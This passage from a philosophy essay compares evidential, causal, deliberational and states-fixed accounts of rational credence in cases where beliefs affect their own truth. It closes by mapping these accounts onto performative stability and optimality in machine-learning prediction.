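Carr points out that the evidential formula breaks down for people who are certain what their own credences are. They give zero probability to having any others, so Cr(S | c) is undefined for every alternative. The causal formula goes wrong in Arrogance. If Dean's current credence is 0.1, the causal theorist advises him to keep it, since he can't change whether he is arrogant and 0.1 is his best estimate. But someone with that credence is 90% likely to be arrogant. Once Dean realises this and moves to 0.9, the probability drops to 10% and he has to move again, so he keeps alternating, as the deployer did when retraining on f(x) = 1 − x.

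Greaves's third theory, the *deliberational* version, deals with this by requiring people to take account of what their own choice reveals. As Dean leans towards a credence, the leaning is evidence about his character, so he updates and applies the causal formula again, until it no longer gives him a reason to change his mind. A person who settles on c has reached such an equilibrium if, for every alternative c′,

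Σ Cr(K | c) × L(c, K) ≤ Σ Cr(K | c) × L(c′, K).

For Dean, the only equilibrium is ½. For Charlie, the equilibrium includes certainty that the colleague is guilty, because the evidence of guilt is conclusive and Charlie's beliefs can't affect the files. That certainty is also a sign that he scrambled the files, so Charlie should give each claim a credence of about ½. Under the simple causal theory, Charlie would keep whatever credence in the claims seemed right before deliberating, which would be 0.75 for someone who initially thought the files equally likely to be scrambled or intact.

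| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Embezzlement (ten claims) | guilt 0, each claim 1 | guilt 1, each claim at its current credence | guilt 1, each claim about ½ |
| Arrogance | ½ | the current credence | ½ |
| Imps | visible child 0, others 1 | visible child 0, others 1 | visible child 0, others 1 |

In Embezzlement too, the evidential theorist gives up accuracy about one claim to gain accuracy about others. With ten claims and a perfect predictor, her expected loss for a credence of y in the colleague's guilt is 1 + 3y − 1.5y², as in Imps, which is lowest at y = 0. The causal and deliberational theorists don't make this trade, because denying his guilt would be evidence that the files are intact but wouldn't cause them to be.

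This distinction doesn't help in Imps, however, because Emily's credence affects what the children do and she knows how. All three formulas therefore assign a loss of 1 to denying that there is a child in front of her and 2.5 to believing it. Greaves found that the deliberational theory handled most of her examples well but that no theory gave the intuitive answer in cases like Imps. She took this as support for the view that epistemic consequentialism, which judges beliefs by their results, doesn't fit the ordinary notion of a rational belief.

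### Why Promotion is a misleading test

In Promotion, all three theories give the answer Greaves defends, a credence of ½, but for a different reason. Greaves's reason is self-consistency: ½ is the only credence that would match Alice's beliefs about the chances once she has taken account of holding it. The three theories instead require Alice to minimize her expected loss, which leads to the same answer only because the boss's response is symmetrical about ½.

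Suppose the chance of promotion is 0.9 − 0.5x, the same formula as in the earlier example of the recommended road. Alice now has to choose between matching the chance and having the lowest loss.

| Alice's credence | Chance of promotion | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (self-consistent) | 0.6 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.575 (most accurate) | 0.6125 | 0.2373 | 0.0014 | 0.23875 |

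All three theories recommend a credence of 0.575, since Alice knows how her boss responds. But if she follows this advice, she knows that the chance is 0.6125, which differs from her credence. If she corrects her credence to 0.6125, the chance falls to about 0.594 and her expected loss rises to about 0.242. This is the same conflict between evidence and accuracy as in Imps, where it is obvious because it concerns a child the agent can plainly see. Here the gap between her credence and the chance is less than four percentage points.

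In the linear model, the self-consistent credence for a self-defeating belief is also the most accurate one only if it is exactly ½ (or if the slope is zero). Otherwise the two differ, but never by more than about five percentage points when the response slopes downwards. In Leap, by contrast, a credence of ½ is self-consistent and the most accurate credences are 0 and 1. Someone who thought only about self-defeating beliefs could easily conclude that self-consistency and accuracy agree.

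The three theories also disagree about Arrogance when it has the same numbers. Suppose that people with credence x in their own arrogance are arrogant with probability 0.9 − 0.5x. The evidential theorist then recommends 0.575, the deliberational theorist recommends 0.6, and the causal theorist still recommends whatever credence Dean has now. So the deliberational theory requires a self-consistent credence when the credence is only a sign of the facts, and the credence with the lowest expected loss when it is a cause. Its success with both Promotion and Arrogance depends on examples in which the same credence meets both requirements.

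### A sentence about one's own credence

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) uses cases in which no credence is self-consistent. Some involve a sentence that is true only if the believer's own credence in it is low. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) discusses one such sentence, π, which states that the probability of π is not greater than ½. If that probability is your own credence, π is true when your credence in it is ½ or less and false when it is more. The response function is 1 up to ½ and 0 above it, as it was for the government that ordered social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeded ½.

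Philosophers had used accuracy to defend *probabilism*, the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. The axioms require your credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. Caie argued that in his cases the most accurate credences break this rule. The table gives the combined Brier loss on π and its negation.

| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | Truth of π | Loss on π | Loss on not-π | Total |
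|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | true | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest total of any pair, although its credences add up to only ½. Your credence in π must be at most ½ for π to be true, so ½ is as close to the truth as it can get. Your credence in the negation doesn't affect whether π is true, so it can be 0, which is exactly right. To satisfy the axioms, you would have to raise it to ½, which would add 0.25 to your loss.

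The usual accuracy argument for probabilism fails here for the same reason that the proof of honest forecasting failed in the newspaper case. The argument is that for any credences that break the probability axioms, some credences that obey them are more accurate in every possible state. For example, the pair 0.75 and 0.25 has a smaller loss than the pair 0.5 and 0 both if π is true (0.125 instead of 0.25) and if π is false (1.125 instead of 1.25). But anyone who switched to 0.75 would make π false, so their loss would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

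The problem can arise without self-reference. Carr describes a handstand that you will manage only if your credence that you will manage it is at most ½, and the most accurate credences are again 0.5 for success and 0 for failure. The problem can also arise without a sharp cut-off. The boss whose response is 0.9 − 0.5x is an example, if we also count Alice's credence that she won't be promoted and assume that only her credence in promotion affects the boss. The most accurate pair is then about 0.543 for promotion and 0.371 for no promotion, which add up to about 0.914. Its total loss is 0.474, compared with 0.4775 for the best pair that obeys the axioms and 0.48 for the self-consistent pair. A freely chosen credence in an event's negation is most accurate when it matches the negation's chance. So whenever the most accurate credence in the event differs from the chance that it produces, the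 two credences will not add up to 1.

A sharp cut-off does have the drawback that no credence is stable. If you have credence ½ in π and know that you do, you can work out that π is true. You then have every reason to raise your credence, but raising it would make π false. Carr doesn't think we can use this case to choose between accuracy and the axioms, because credences that break the axioms seem irrational to many people and those that obey them are unstable. Konek and Levinstein accept that someone in this position will be irrational whatever they believe.

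Others revise the requirements for rational credence. Campbell-Moore suggests that people should judge possible credences by how accurate these look from the point of view of their current ones. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that the rational response to a sentence like π is to suspend judgment. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* (2018), Caie argued that in many cases the approach he had used earlier makes all credences rational, or none, or gives no verdict, because people's credences often don't include the necessary information about how the facts depend on what they believe.

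### What intuitions about the cases can settle

Greaves used intuitions about rational belief to test her theories, but she reported that not everyone shared those intuitions. Even the verdict on Imps has opponents. The notes *Counterfactualism Handout* defend a norm against critics who say it permits epistemic bribes. Someone who thinks accuracy is the only goal of belief can accept that Emily should deny that the child is there, if she can. They can regard the contrary intuition as a habit formed in ordinary life, where denying what we see doesn't make us more accurate about anything else.

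Intuitions about Leap are less settled still. Greaves wrote that she felt pulled in two directions. Certainty would lead to a perfect match with the truth, but any other credence would match the chance. Later in the paper she counted it in favour of the evidential and causal theories that they permit only 0 and 1. Carr disagrees and gives three arguments that the evidence can support a credence in between:

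- You might have good evidence, from past experience or a brain scan, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. It would be strange if rationality required you to ignore this.
- Learning that your chance will equal your credence tells you nothing for or against success, so it seems reasonable to respond with a credence of ½.
- It would be odd if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

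These arguments give good reason to think that supporting a credence differs from making it accurate. They don't show which of the two a rational person should care about, and a defender of accuracy could accept all three arguments. They also put the defender in conflict with *conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, your new credence should equal your old credence on the supposition that what you have learned is true. If that conditional credence was ½ before you learned how the handstand works, your credence should be ½ afterwards, yet ½ has the highest expected loss of any credence.

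Practical interests can also distort our judgments about these cases. Bob's desire to survive gives him an excellent reason to be confident, but that reason has nothing to do with accuracy. Carr notes the same problem with the handstand. To check for it, we can ask whether it would be equally rational for Bob to be certain that he will fall, since that credence is just as accurate. Anyone who finds certainty of success more reasonable than certainty of failure must be considering something besides the Brier loss.

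Intuitions can also change with the background evidence. Carr cites a case by Selim Berker (2013) in which a patient knows that 80% of people with her illness don't recover, but she would recover if she believed she would. Berker asks whether she is epistemically required to believe it, and the intuitive answer is no, although the belief would be correct. In Leap, Bob has no comparable evidence against success, and more people may be willing to accept his being certain that he will succeed.

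Intuitions are also too coarse to decide between credences that are close together. Few people could reliably intuit whether Alice's credence should be 0.6 or 0.575, and arithmetic can't settle it either, because each credence is the right answer to a different question.

Carr gives another case that challenges both standards. Suppose that if you adopt a credence of 0.79, the chance of the event will be 0.79, but if you adopt any other credence, the chance will be 0.5 higher or lower than that credence. Then 0.79 is the only self-consistent credence and also the most accurate, with an expected loss of 0.166, while every other credence has a loss of at least 0.25. Yet Carr denies that what you have learned supports the event to degree 0.79, and it is hard to see how it could before you have adopted any credence. Once you have adopted 0.79, however, you know that the chance is 0.79, and no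 other credence would fit your evidence. Whether 0.79 is the rational credence therefore depends on whether the relevant evidence is what you have before or after adopting it.

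## Whether to hold the facts fixed when judging a credence

Alice's second boss promotes her with chance 0.9 − 0.5x, so her most accurate credence is 0.575 and her self-consistent credence is 0.6. *Consequentialist evaluation* judges each credence by the accuracy that would result from adopting it, and favours 0.575. *States-fixed evaluation* judges rival credences against the same set of facts. It favours 0.6, because once she holds that credence, no other fits the facts better.

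### The case for counting consequences

Greaves pointed out that if accuracy is what makes credences good, it seems paradoxical to forbid a credence that would lead to more accuracy. Moral philosophers have long discussed the same puzzle about the rule against killing, which most people think applies even when killing one person would prevent several other killings.

The analogy with ethics can also count against consequentialist evaluation. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that theories deriving what people should believe from what is good allow implausible trade-offs, as such theories often do in ethics. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, reply that his arguments don't undermine reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But reliabilism assesses processes,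 so defending it wouldn't settle whether Emily should disbelieve in the child in front of her. Caie is unsure that such trade-offs refute consequentialism about credences. He thinks that if a simple, principled theory gave sensible verdicts in enough central cases, it would be hard to say whether its odd verdicts were counterexamples or surprising discoveries.

Greaves also considered a compromise that treats the evidence as a *side-constraint*, a limit on what a person may do in pursuit of accuracy. Emily's evidence that there is a child in front of her would then rule out the bribe, however much accuracy she would gain by taking it. Greaves worried that this constraint has no consequentialist rationale, because if accuracy is the only good, it is unclear why the evidence should ever stop people from getting more of it.

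One way to make the constraint precise is to allow only self-consistent credences and then choose the most accurate of them. Emily should then be certain about the visible child, and Alice should have credence 0.6. In Leap, every credence is self-consistent, so the constraint excludes nothing, and the most accurate credences for Bob are certainty of success and certainty of failure. This version of the constraint doesn't answer Greaves's worry, though.

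### Fitting the mind to the world

Konek and Levinstein defend states-fixed evaluation while keeping accuracy as the only epistemic good. They start with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, his mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the list, since people satisfy them by changing the world, and beliefs are like the record. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*.

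Konek and Levinstein infer that an action is good to the extent that it causes the world to be as the agent wants, whereas a belief is good to the extent that it is accurate. They illustrate this with God's belief that there is light. If the belief causes the light, it has epistemic value once it is true, but not because it caused the light.

They then apply one rule to both, which is to prefer whatever you estimate to have the most value. For an act A, the value in a possible state of the world S is the desirability of S multiplied by

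Cr(S ‖ A) / Cr(S),

where Cr(S ‖ A) is your credence in S on the supposition that you were to do A. This ratio measures how far the act helps to bring S about. In one of their examples, someone on a rooftop with a rifle considers shooting a despot. The state in which they shoot and the despot dies has a desirability of 10, and shooting would raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.4, so the value of shooting in that state is 10 × 0.4/0.3, or about 13.3.

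The supposition is about what would happen, which differs from learning that something did happen. Most people are nearly certain that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but they don't believe that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have.

To estimate the total value of an act, a person averages its value over all the states, giving each state the weight Cr(S). This weight cancels the bottom of the ratio. So for someone who cares only about accuracy, the expected loss of *adopting* the credences b is

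Σ Cr(S ‖ b) × L(b, S),

which amounts to Greaves's causal theory. The value of *having* the credences b includes no ratio, because a belief gets no credit for its influence. Its expected loss is

Σ Cr(S) × L(b, S).

Both formulas use the same losses L(b, S) and differ only in their weights. In the formula for acts, the weights depend on the credences being evaluated, whereas the formula for states of belief (*credal states*) uses the same weights for all rival credences.

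Konek and Levinstein use the two formulas to explain why people feel torn about Imps. Disbelieving in the child is the act that would give Emily the most accuracy, but it would put her in a credal state that compares badly with others. They hold that epistemic rationality concerns only credal states. A person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other credal state to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. Choosing the act that produces the most accuracy is a matter of practical rationality, even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

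Their main argument for this division is that any action can be judged by the accuracy it produces. Building the Large Hadron Collider made people's beliefs more accurate. Reading your sister's diary might make yours more accurate, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you leave it closed. Konek and Levinstein conclude that the act of adopting a credence should get no special treatment just because it concerns belief.

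They also doubt that "adopting a credence" refers to a single act. Suppose Emily has two mental switches that would give her the same credences. If she uses one, the children in the summerhouse respond to her beliefs as before. If she uses the other, each child has a 50% chance of coming out whatever she believes. The accuracy of her credences then depends on which switch she uses as well as on the credences themselves. A consequentialist could reply by evaluating each switch separately, as decision theorists do with any action that can be performed in more than one way, but the theory would then evaluate switches as much as beliefs.

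The step from direction of fit to the formula for states is less secure. A consequentialist can agree that a belief gets no extra credit for causing its own truth, and still judge each belief by how well it fits the world in which someone holds it. Bob's certainty that he will land safely perfectly fits the world in which he is certain. Anscombe's example doesn't show that we should instead judge that certainty by a world in which he is doubtful. Konek and Levinstein argue that we should because a pure observer, who sees no value in influencing what she studies, would assess her beliefs this way. Consequentialists have no evident reason to accept that standard when the observer's beliefs influence the outcome.

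### Deferring to known chances

The formula for states doesn't by itself rule out Emily's credences if she takes the bribe. Under a proper scoring rule, people with coherent credences expect their own to be the most accurate. If Emily gives credence 0 to the visible child and 1 to each of the others, then, calculated from those credences, her expected loss is 0, and the expected loss of giving 1 to the visible child and ½ to each of the others is 3.5.

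Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called *Deference to Chance*. Under this principle, people who know the chances but have different credences should use the chances, not their own credences, to estimate the inaccuracy of any credences. Emily knows that the chance of a child being in front of her is 1, so she should estimate her own loss at 1. The table shows what happens if she repeatedly moves to the credal state she ought to prefer.

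| Credence in visible child | Credence in each other child | Chance that each other child comes out | Expected loss | Preferred credences on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1, with a loss of 0 |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | 5 | 1 and ½, with a loss of 2.5 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 2.5 | the same |

Emily gives up the bribe because she expects her loss to fall from 1 to 0, but it rises to 5. She ends with a loss of 2.5, holding the only credences she has no reason to change. Konek and Levinstein accept that this outcome is less accurate than taking the bribe.

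They justify the principle with Richard Pettigrew's argument for the Principal Principle, the norm that credences should match known chances. When someone's estimates differ from those based on the chances, the corrected estimates have a lower expected error under every chance function that the evidence allows. But this argument compares both sets of estimates against the same chances. It is itself a states-fixed evaluation, so it gives no independent reason to evaluate credences that way.

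Konek and Levinstein also admit that the principle isn't general, and claim only that it works for the kinds of cases they discuss. It gives the wrong answer when someone could gain accuracy by forming false beliefs about the chances themselves. Suppose the other children would all come out if Emily became certain that the chance of a child being in front of her was 0. If she managed this, she would defer to that mistaken chance, and her credences would look perfect to her. Konek and Levinstein could still call Emily irrational because of what she *ought* to prefer given her evidence, but that would explain her irrationality by what her evidence supports rather than by accuracy.

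### Objections to judging only the state

On this account, people learn that their state of belief is bad, but not always which one to adopt instead. In Promotion, if Alice has any credence x other than ½, she ought to prefer 1 − x, so she keeps alternating between the two, as Dean did, and never prefers ½ most. Konek and Levinstein therefore find a conflict in this case, where Greaves had seen none.

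Konek and Levinstein respond to the objection that a theory of rationality should guide people. They say that their theory does so indirectly. In Promotion, adopting a credence of ½ is the only act that leads to a state a rational person could be in, so in a loose sense it is the rational act.

They attribute to Carr a more serious objection, that their account defeats its own purpose. Philosophers turned to accuracy to explain why rational people obey norms such as the axioms of probability, arguing that obeying them is a good means to accuracy. But Emily obeys the norms and knows that she would be more accurate if she broke them.

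Konek and Levinstein reply that the norms are a means to accuracy obtained in the right way. They compare two ways to choose a birthday present for your partner. You can find out what she wants and buy it, or you can buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill guarantees that the present matches her desires, but giving it to her is not a good way to choose presents.

The comparison works well for the visible child, who is there whatever Emily thinks, just as the partner has desires before anyone goes shopping. It works less well for Bob, whose chance of success has no value until his credence is settled. He therefore can't find out the chance first and then fit his credence to it. Accordingly, Konek and Levinstein's account allows any credence at all in his case.

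Their account can also leave people with no rational option, as it does with the sentence π. In another of their cases, a boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below ½, and certain not to if it is ½ or more. Konek and Levinstein argue that the same is true of practical rationality. In their example, Betsy can press one of two buttons whose payoffs depend on which she prefers. If she prefers one, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, button A pays $10 and button B pays nothing, so whether she prefers A, B or neither, she ought to have a different preference.

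Consequentialist evaluation does give an answer of ½ for this boss, but as with π, Alice would have reason to abandon that credence as soon as she held it.

| Case | Most accurate if adopted | No better rival on the same facts | Self-consistent first, then most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imps | visible child 0, others 1 | visible child 1, others ½ | visible child 1, others ½ |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | any | 0 or 1 |
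| Promotion | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Promotion with chance 0.9 − 0.5x | 0.575 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Promotion with a cut-off at ½ | ½ | none | none |

### Carr's dilemma

Carr argues that each kind of evaluation has an unavoidable problem. Consequentialist rules fit the idea that belief aims at the truth, but they conflict with norms such as conditionalization and the axioms of probability. States-fixed rules preserve those norms, but they sometimes permit or require credences that a person can be certain are less accurate than others she could have had, so their defenders can't justify them by appealing to the aim of accuracy.

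Carr returns to the handstand example to show that states-fixed rules don't measure expected accuracy in the ordinary sense. Your chance of managing the handstand equals your credence that you will, so you know in advance that if you become certain of success, your belief will be perfectly accurate. An expected value should equal the actual value whenever a person knows the actual value, so certainty should have an expected loss of 0. But if your current credence in success is ½, the states-fixed formula gives certainty an expected loss of 0.5 and a credence of ½ an expected loss of only 0.25. The formula counts cases in which you are certain of success but fail, which you know can't happen.

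Carr concludes that the formula measures the accuracy of a *credence function*, a mathematical object that assigns numbers to propositions whether or not anyone believes anything. It is then unclear why people should care about the accuracy of such objects when their own beliefs could be more accurate. Konek and Levinstein would say that they are evaluating how well credal states fit the world, regardless of who is in those states. That gives the formula a meaning, since one can judge the accuracy of a map that nobody uses, but it doesn't explain why the formula's results should determine what a person believes.

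James Joyce, who gave the best-known accuracy argument for the axioms of probability in 1998, suggested in a 2013 talk that the conflict between accuracy and the norms was only apparent. Suppose a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem is offered a pill, before the predictor acts, that will make her take only the closed box. She should swallow it, although taking one box later is still a mistake by her own theory. Similarly, it could be wise to adopt certain credences even though it is irrational to have them.

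Carr replies that this can't explain the handstand case. Being certain that you will succeed breaks no axiom, and it fits the facts once you are certain. The only objection is that you didn't become certain by conditionalization, which would have left your credence at ½. A theory gives conflicting verdicts if it recommends the change because it leads to accuracy but condemns it because it breaks the rule for changing beliefs.

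Those who hold the facts fixed also disagree about the handstand. If you judge the options by the credence you had before, only ½ is acceptable, which is the verdict conditionalization supports. If you judge each credence from the point of view of someone who has it, as Konek and Levinstein do, every credence is acceptable, including one you reached by ignoring conditionalization. Their account therefore doesn't secure all the norms Carr wants to keep.

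Defenders of states-fixed rules might say that these rules condemn only what is worse as a matter of logic, while consequentialist rules depend on contingent facts such as mind-reading children. Carr answers with credences about one's own credences. Suppose you now think it 50% likely that you will have a particular credence tomorrow. If you end up certain of whether you have it, and right, your loss on that question is 0. The states-fixed formula gives this an expected loss of 0.5, and gives being undecided 0.25. Yet as a matter of logic, someone who is certain and right about her own credence is more accurate than someone who is undecided. The formula can even permit people to be certain of something and also certain that they don't believe it.

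Consequentialist rules go too far the other way by requiring people to be certain of what their own credences are. Carr objects that introspection is fallible and that people can have good evidence of this. Konek and Levinstein avoid the difficulty by assuming that Emily, Bob and Alice can always tell what their credences are.

Carr prefers to keep the norms and look for a new rationale. The states-fixed rules seem to agree with the principle that people should believe what their evidence supports, but she thought nobody had shown why. A theory with two levels might provide the rationale. It would say that people should believe what their evidence supports, and it would use accuracy only to explain the structure of support. Support that broke the axioms of probability would be a worse guide to the truth in every possible case. On this theory, gains in accuracy on other questions would not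 justify a false belief about the visible child, because Emily's evidence supports the same conclusion about that child whatever she believes. But such a theory assumes that people should follow their evidence, which is what Greaves wanted a consequentialist to explain.

A consequentialist evaluation could also aim at matching the chances instead of at truth. Each credence would then have a loss of (x − f(x))², the miscalibration part of the Brier loss. Alice's credence would be 0.6, Bob's could be anything, and Emily would believe what she sees. Carr objects that this would still let people change their minds in ways that conditionalization forbids. It also doesn't stop all bribes. Suppose that each of the ten children comes out only if Emily's credence that he will is ½ or less, but that all ten stay inside if she denies that there is a child in front of her. If she believes her eyes, the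 gap between her credence and the chance is at least ½ for each of the ten, so her total loss is at least 2.5. If she denies what she sees and expects the others to stay inside, her loss is 1.

### Credences for use

Joyce gives a different reply in "Accuracy, Ratification, and the Scope of Epistemic Consequentialism", a chapter in *Epistemic Consequentialism* (2018), edited by Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn. He argues that people have credences in order to use them, for instance to estimate quantities or set prices for bets. According to Sylvan's *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, Joyce applies the consequentialist framework only to agents who are committed to using the credences they choose in these ways.

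Emily could not use a credence of 0 that the child she sees is there. With that credence she would bet everything she owns, at any odds, that no child is there, and she can see that she would lose. If she declines the bet, Joyce would say she doesn't really have the credence. The same test applies to Alice, whose gap is smaller. With a credence of 0.575, she should be glad to sell for 59 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if she is promoted. She knows her chance is 0.6125, so she expects to lose about two cents on each ticket.

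Joyce makes this precise with *ratifiability*. A credal state is rational only if, on the supposition that you will adopt it, no alternative has better expected accuracy. This resembles Greaves's deliberational theory, except that Greaves lets each alternative change the facts, while Joyce holds fixed the facts that go with the supposed state. On the supposition that Emily will deny that the visible child is there, all the children are outside, and believing in every one of them would be more accurate. So the credal state in which she denies the visible child is not ratifiable.

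This is a better reason for holding the facts fixed than direction of fit alone, because it explains what goes wrong for the person who takes the bribe. She has beliefs that she can't act on. One weakness is that the test rules out even slight doubt about what your own credences are, because having the same credences and being certain what they are would always be more accurate. As Carr argues, such doubt can be perfectly reasonable.

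The appeal to use may also undermine the original reason for talking about accuracy. Philosophers already had an argument that credences should obey the axioms of probability, because people whose credences break them will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. Many thought this was only a practical reason, and Joyce's 1998 argument was supposed to give a reason that didn't depend on betting. If credences are judged by how well they serve in bets, the older argument may have been enough.

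Sylvan thinks Joyce's restriction may be the best way to keep something close to consequentialism without the trade-offs. But he doubts the restriction covers belief in general, because it can be reasonable to treat a claim as true in a betting market even when it would be wrong to commit oneself to it.

### Accepting the trade-offs

Pettigrew's chapter in the same collection, "Making Things Right", rejects Konek and Levinstein's defence and keeps consequentialist evaluation. He argues that the intuition that Emily should refuse the bribe is mistaken, and he offers empirical evidence for this error theory. He also claims that epistemic rationality must sanction trade-offs if people are to have a reason to care about it. This makes Greaves's paradox an argument for trade-offs, since someone who cares about accuracy has no obvious reason to care about a standard that gives them less of it.

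Julia Driver suggests a related view in the collection, that the fundamental norms permit trade-offs but are not the norms people should follow when deciding what to believe. Moral philosophers say something similar about happiness, which people may get less of if they always aim at it. Sylvan asks whether belief has any true parallel to this.

An error theory can explain the intuition as a habit formed in ordinary life. But people would have this habit whether or not it was right to follow it in the garden, so the explanation doesn't by itself show that the intuition is wrong.

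Caie raises a problem that an error theory about bribes doesn't address. To calculate the expected loss of adopting a credence, a person needs opinions about what would be true if she adopted it. Suppose someone has a credence about whether it will rain but has never thought about the effects of her beliefs. The possibility that it will rain includes worlds in which it would have stayed dry if she had been more confident of rain. Those worlds are far-fetched, but nobody can rule them out by reasoning alone. If she can't consider such dependencies and hasn't otherwise excluded them, the expected loss of a credence of 0.3 in rain is undefined for her.

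This is why Caie thinks consequentialism often permits every credence, or none, or gives no verdict. A consequentialist could limit the theory to ideal thinkers who have considered every dependency, but then it would not apply to most of the people whose beliefs it was meant to judge. The states-fixed formula needs only a thinker's credence in rain and the loss in each kind of weather.

In later work, Marxen (2021) argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* that theories that treat epistemic norms as means of acquiring accuracy have trouble with credences about the future.

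### Producing accuracy or respecting the truth

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who holds the facts fixed is still a consequentialist. Konek and Levinstein say yes, because on their view what is good settles what is rational. Caie describes their account as distinctively non-consequentialist. Sylvan argues that a consequentialist has to count all the consequences, so a theory that uses a prior rule to exclude some of them is not consequentialist, even if it is stated only in terms of accuracy.

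On Sylvan's criterion, Konek and Levinstein's account looks much like Greaves's side-constraint, with direction of fit as the prior rule. Greaves worried that such a constraint has no consequentialist rationale, but it may have another kind. Sylvan distinguishes values that people should bring about from values that they should respect. Respecting people, for example, has nothing to do with producing more of them. He thinks that rationality consists in respecting a more basic value of the second kind.

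If that value is truth, forbidding the bribe is no longer paradoxical. Emily respects the truth by believing what she sees, and making ten other beliefs come true would not make up for failing to do so. Pettigrew's question of why anyone should care would then have the same kind of answer as the question of why one shouldn't kill one person to prevent several killings. That answer persuades many people but not consequentialists. Respect for truth also gives Bob no guidance, because there is no truth about his chance of landing safely for him to respect until he settles on a credence.

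## How closely the two frameworks correspond

With her second boss, Alice's most accurate credence, 0.575, is what machine-learning researchers would call performatively optimal, and her self-consistent one, 0.6, is what they would call performatively stable. Oesterheld and colleagues noticed the connection in 2023. They discuss Greaves's paper as related work, and in an appendix they match her evidential theory with optimal forecasts and her deliberational theory with stable ones. Nobody seems to have developed the comparison much since. The frameworks share most of their mathematics but differ in their assumptions about knowledge, causation and belief.

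### The translation

Let c be a credal state, with one credence for each of a finite list of propositions, and let D(c) be the chances of the possible states of the world once someone has adopted c. The credal state takes the place of the model's parameters, and the Brier loss L(c, S) takes the place of the model's loss. The decoupled risk is then

DPR(c, c′) = Σ D(c)(S) × L(c′, S),

which is the expected loss of the credences c′ in the world that adopting c produces.

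Greaves's causal formula averages the loss of a credal state c over dependency hypotheses. Someone who knows how the chances respond to her credences is certain of one such hypothesis, and under it the expected loss of c is DPR(c, c), the performative risk of c. For her, the causally best credal state is therefore the performatively optimal one.

The result also holds for someone who is unsure of the response function. The expected Brier loss is linear in the chance of the event, so averaging the losses over the hypotheses gives the same number as averaging the chances first. Suppose Alice thinks her chance is equally likely to be 0.9 − 0.5x, where x is her credence, or 0.9 regardless of x. She can then treat it as 0.9 − 0.25x, and her most accurate credence is about 0.683.

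States-fixed evaluation uses the same probabilities to assess every rival credal state. If Alice holds c, knows that she holds it and defers to the chances, those probabilities are D(c), and she estimates the loss of a rival c′ as DPR(c, c′). She ought to prefer the c′ that minimizes this estimate, which is also the one that a round of retraining would produce. Under the Brier loss, that c′ matches the chances. In Promotion, retraining therefore changes a credence of x to 1 − x, and the next round changes it back.

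Alice has no reason to prefer another state to her own exactly when DPR(c, c) ≤ DPR(c, c′) for every c′, which is the definition of performative stability. For any given chances, the only credences with the lowest loss are the chances themselves, so a credal state meets this condition if and only if it equals the chances it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that stable and self-consistent forecasts are likewise equivalent under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which the true probability is the only best report.

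| Philosophy | Machine learning | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of adopting c, given a known response | Performative risk | DPR(c, c) |
| Expected loss of c′ as judged by someone who holds c | Decoupled risk | DPR(c, c′) |
| State that the holder of c ought to prefer | Retrained model | the c′ with the lowest DPR(c, c′) |
| Causally best state | Performatively optimal model | the c with the lowest DPR(c, c) |
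| State whose holder has no reason to prefer another | Performatively stable model | c with DPR(c, c) ≤ DPR(c, c′) for all c′ |

The translation also locates the disagreement. When someone moves from c to c′, the change in her expected loss has two parts:

DPR(c′, c′) − DPR(c, c) = [DPR(c, c′) − DPR(c, c)] + [DPR(c′, c′) − DPR(c, c′)].

The first bracket compares the two sets of credences under the old chances. The second holds the new credences fixed and measures how much the change in the chances improves their accuracy. The brackets correspond to *learning* and *steering*, the two mechanisms that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish in performative prediction.

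| Move from the stable to the optimal state | Loss before | Learning | Steering | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, 0.75 to 0.833 | 0.1875 | +0.0069 | −0.0111 | 0.1833 |
| Alice, 0.6 to 0.575 | 0.24 | +0.000625 | −0.001875 | 0.23875 |
| Bob in Leap, ½ to 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Emily in Imps, taking the bribe | 2.5 | +3.5 | −5 | 1 |

From a stable state, learning by definition can't improve accuracy, so any gain must come from steering. Konek and Levinstein's distinction between directions of fit concerns the same split, since learning fits the mind to the world and steering fits the world to the mind. The philosophers disagree about whether gains from steering count towards the rationality of a belief.

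Researchers who study repeated forecasting define *regret* as the gap between a forecaster's total score and that of the best rival, but they differ on which outcomes to use when scoring the rivals. Oesterheld and colleagues use the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own predictions. They contrast this with the definition of Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022), who score each rival on the outcomes that the rival's predictions would have produced. Under that second definition, a forecaster's average regret approaches zero only if she converges on optimal predictions.

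### Where the probabilities come from

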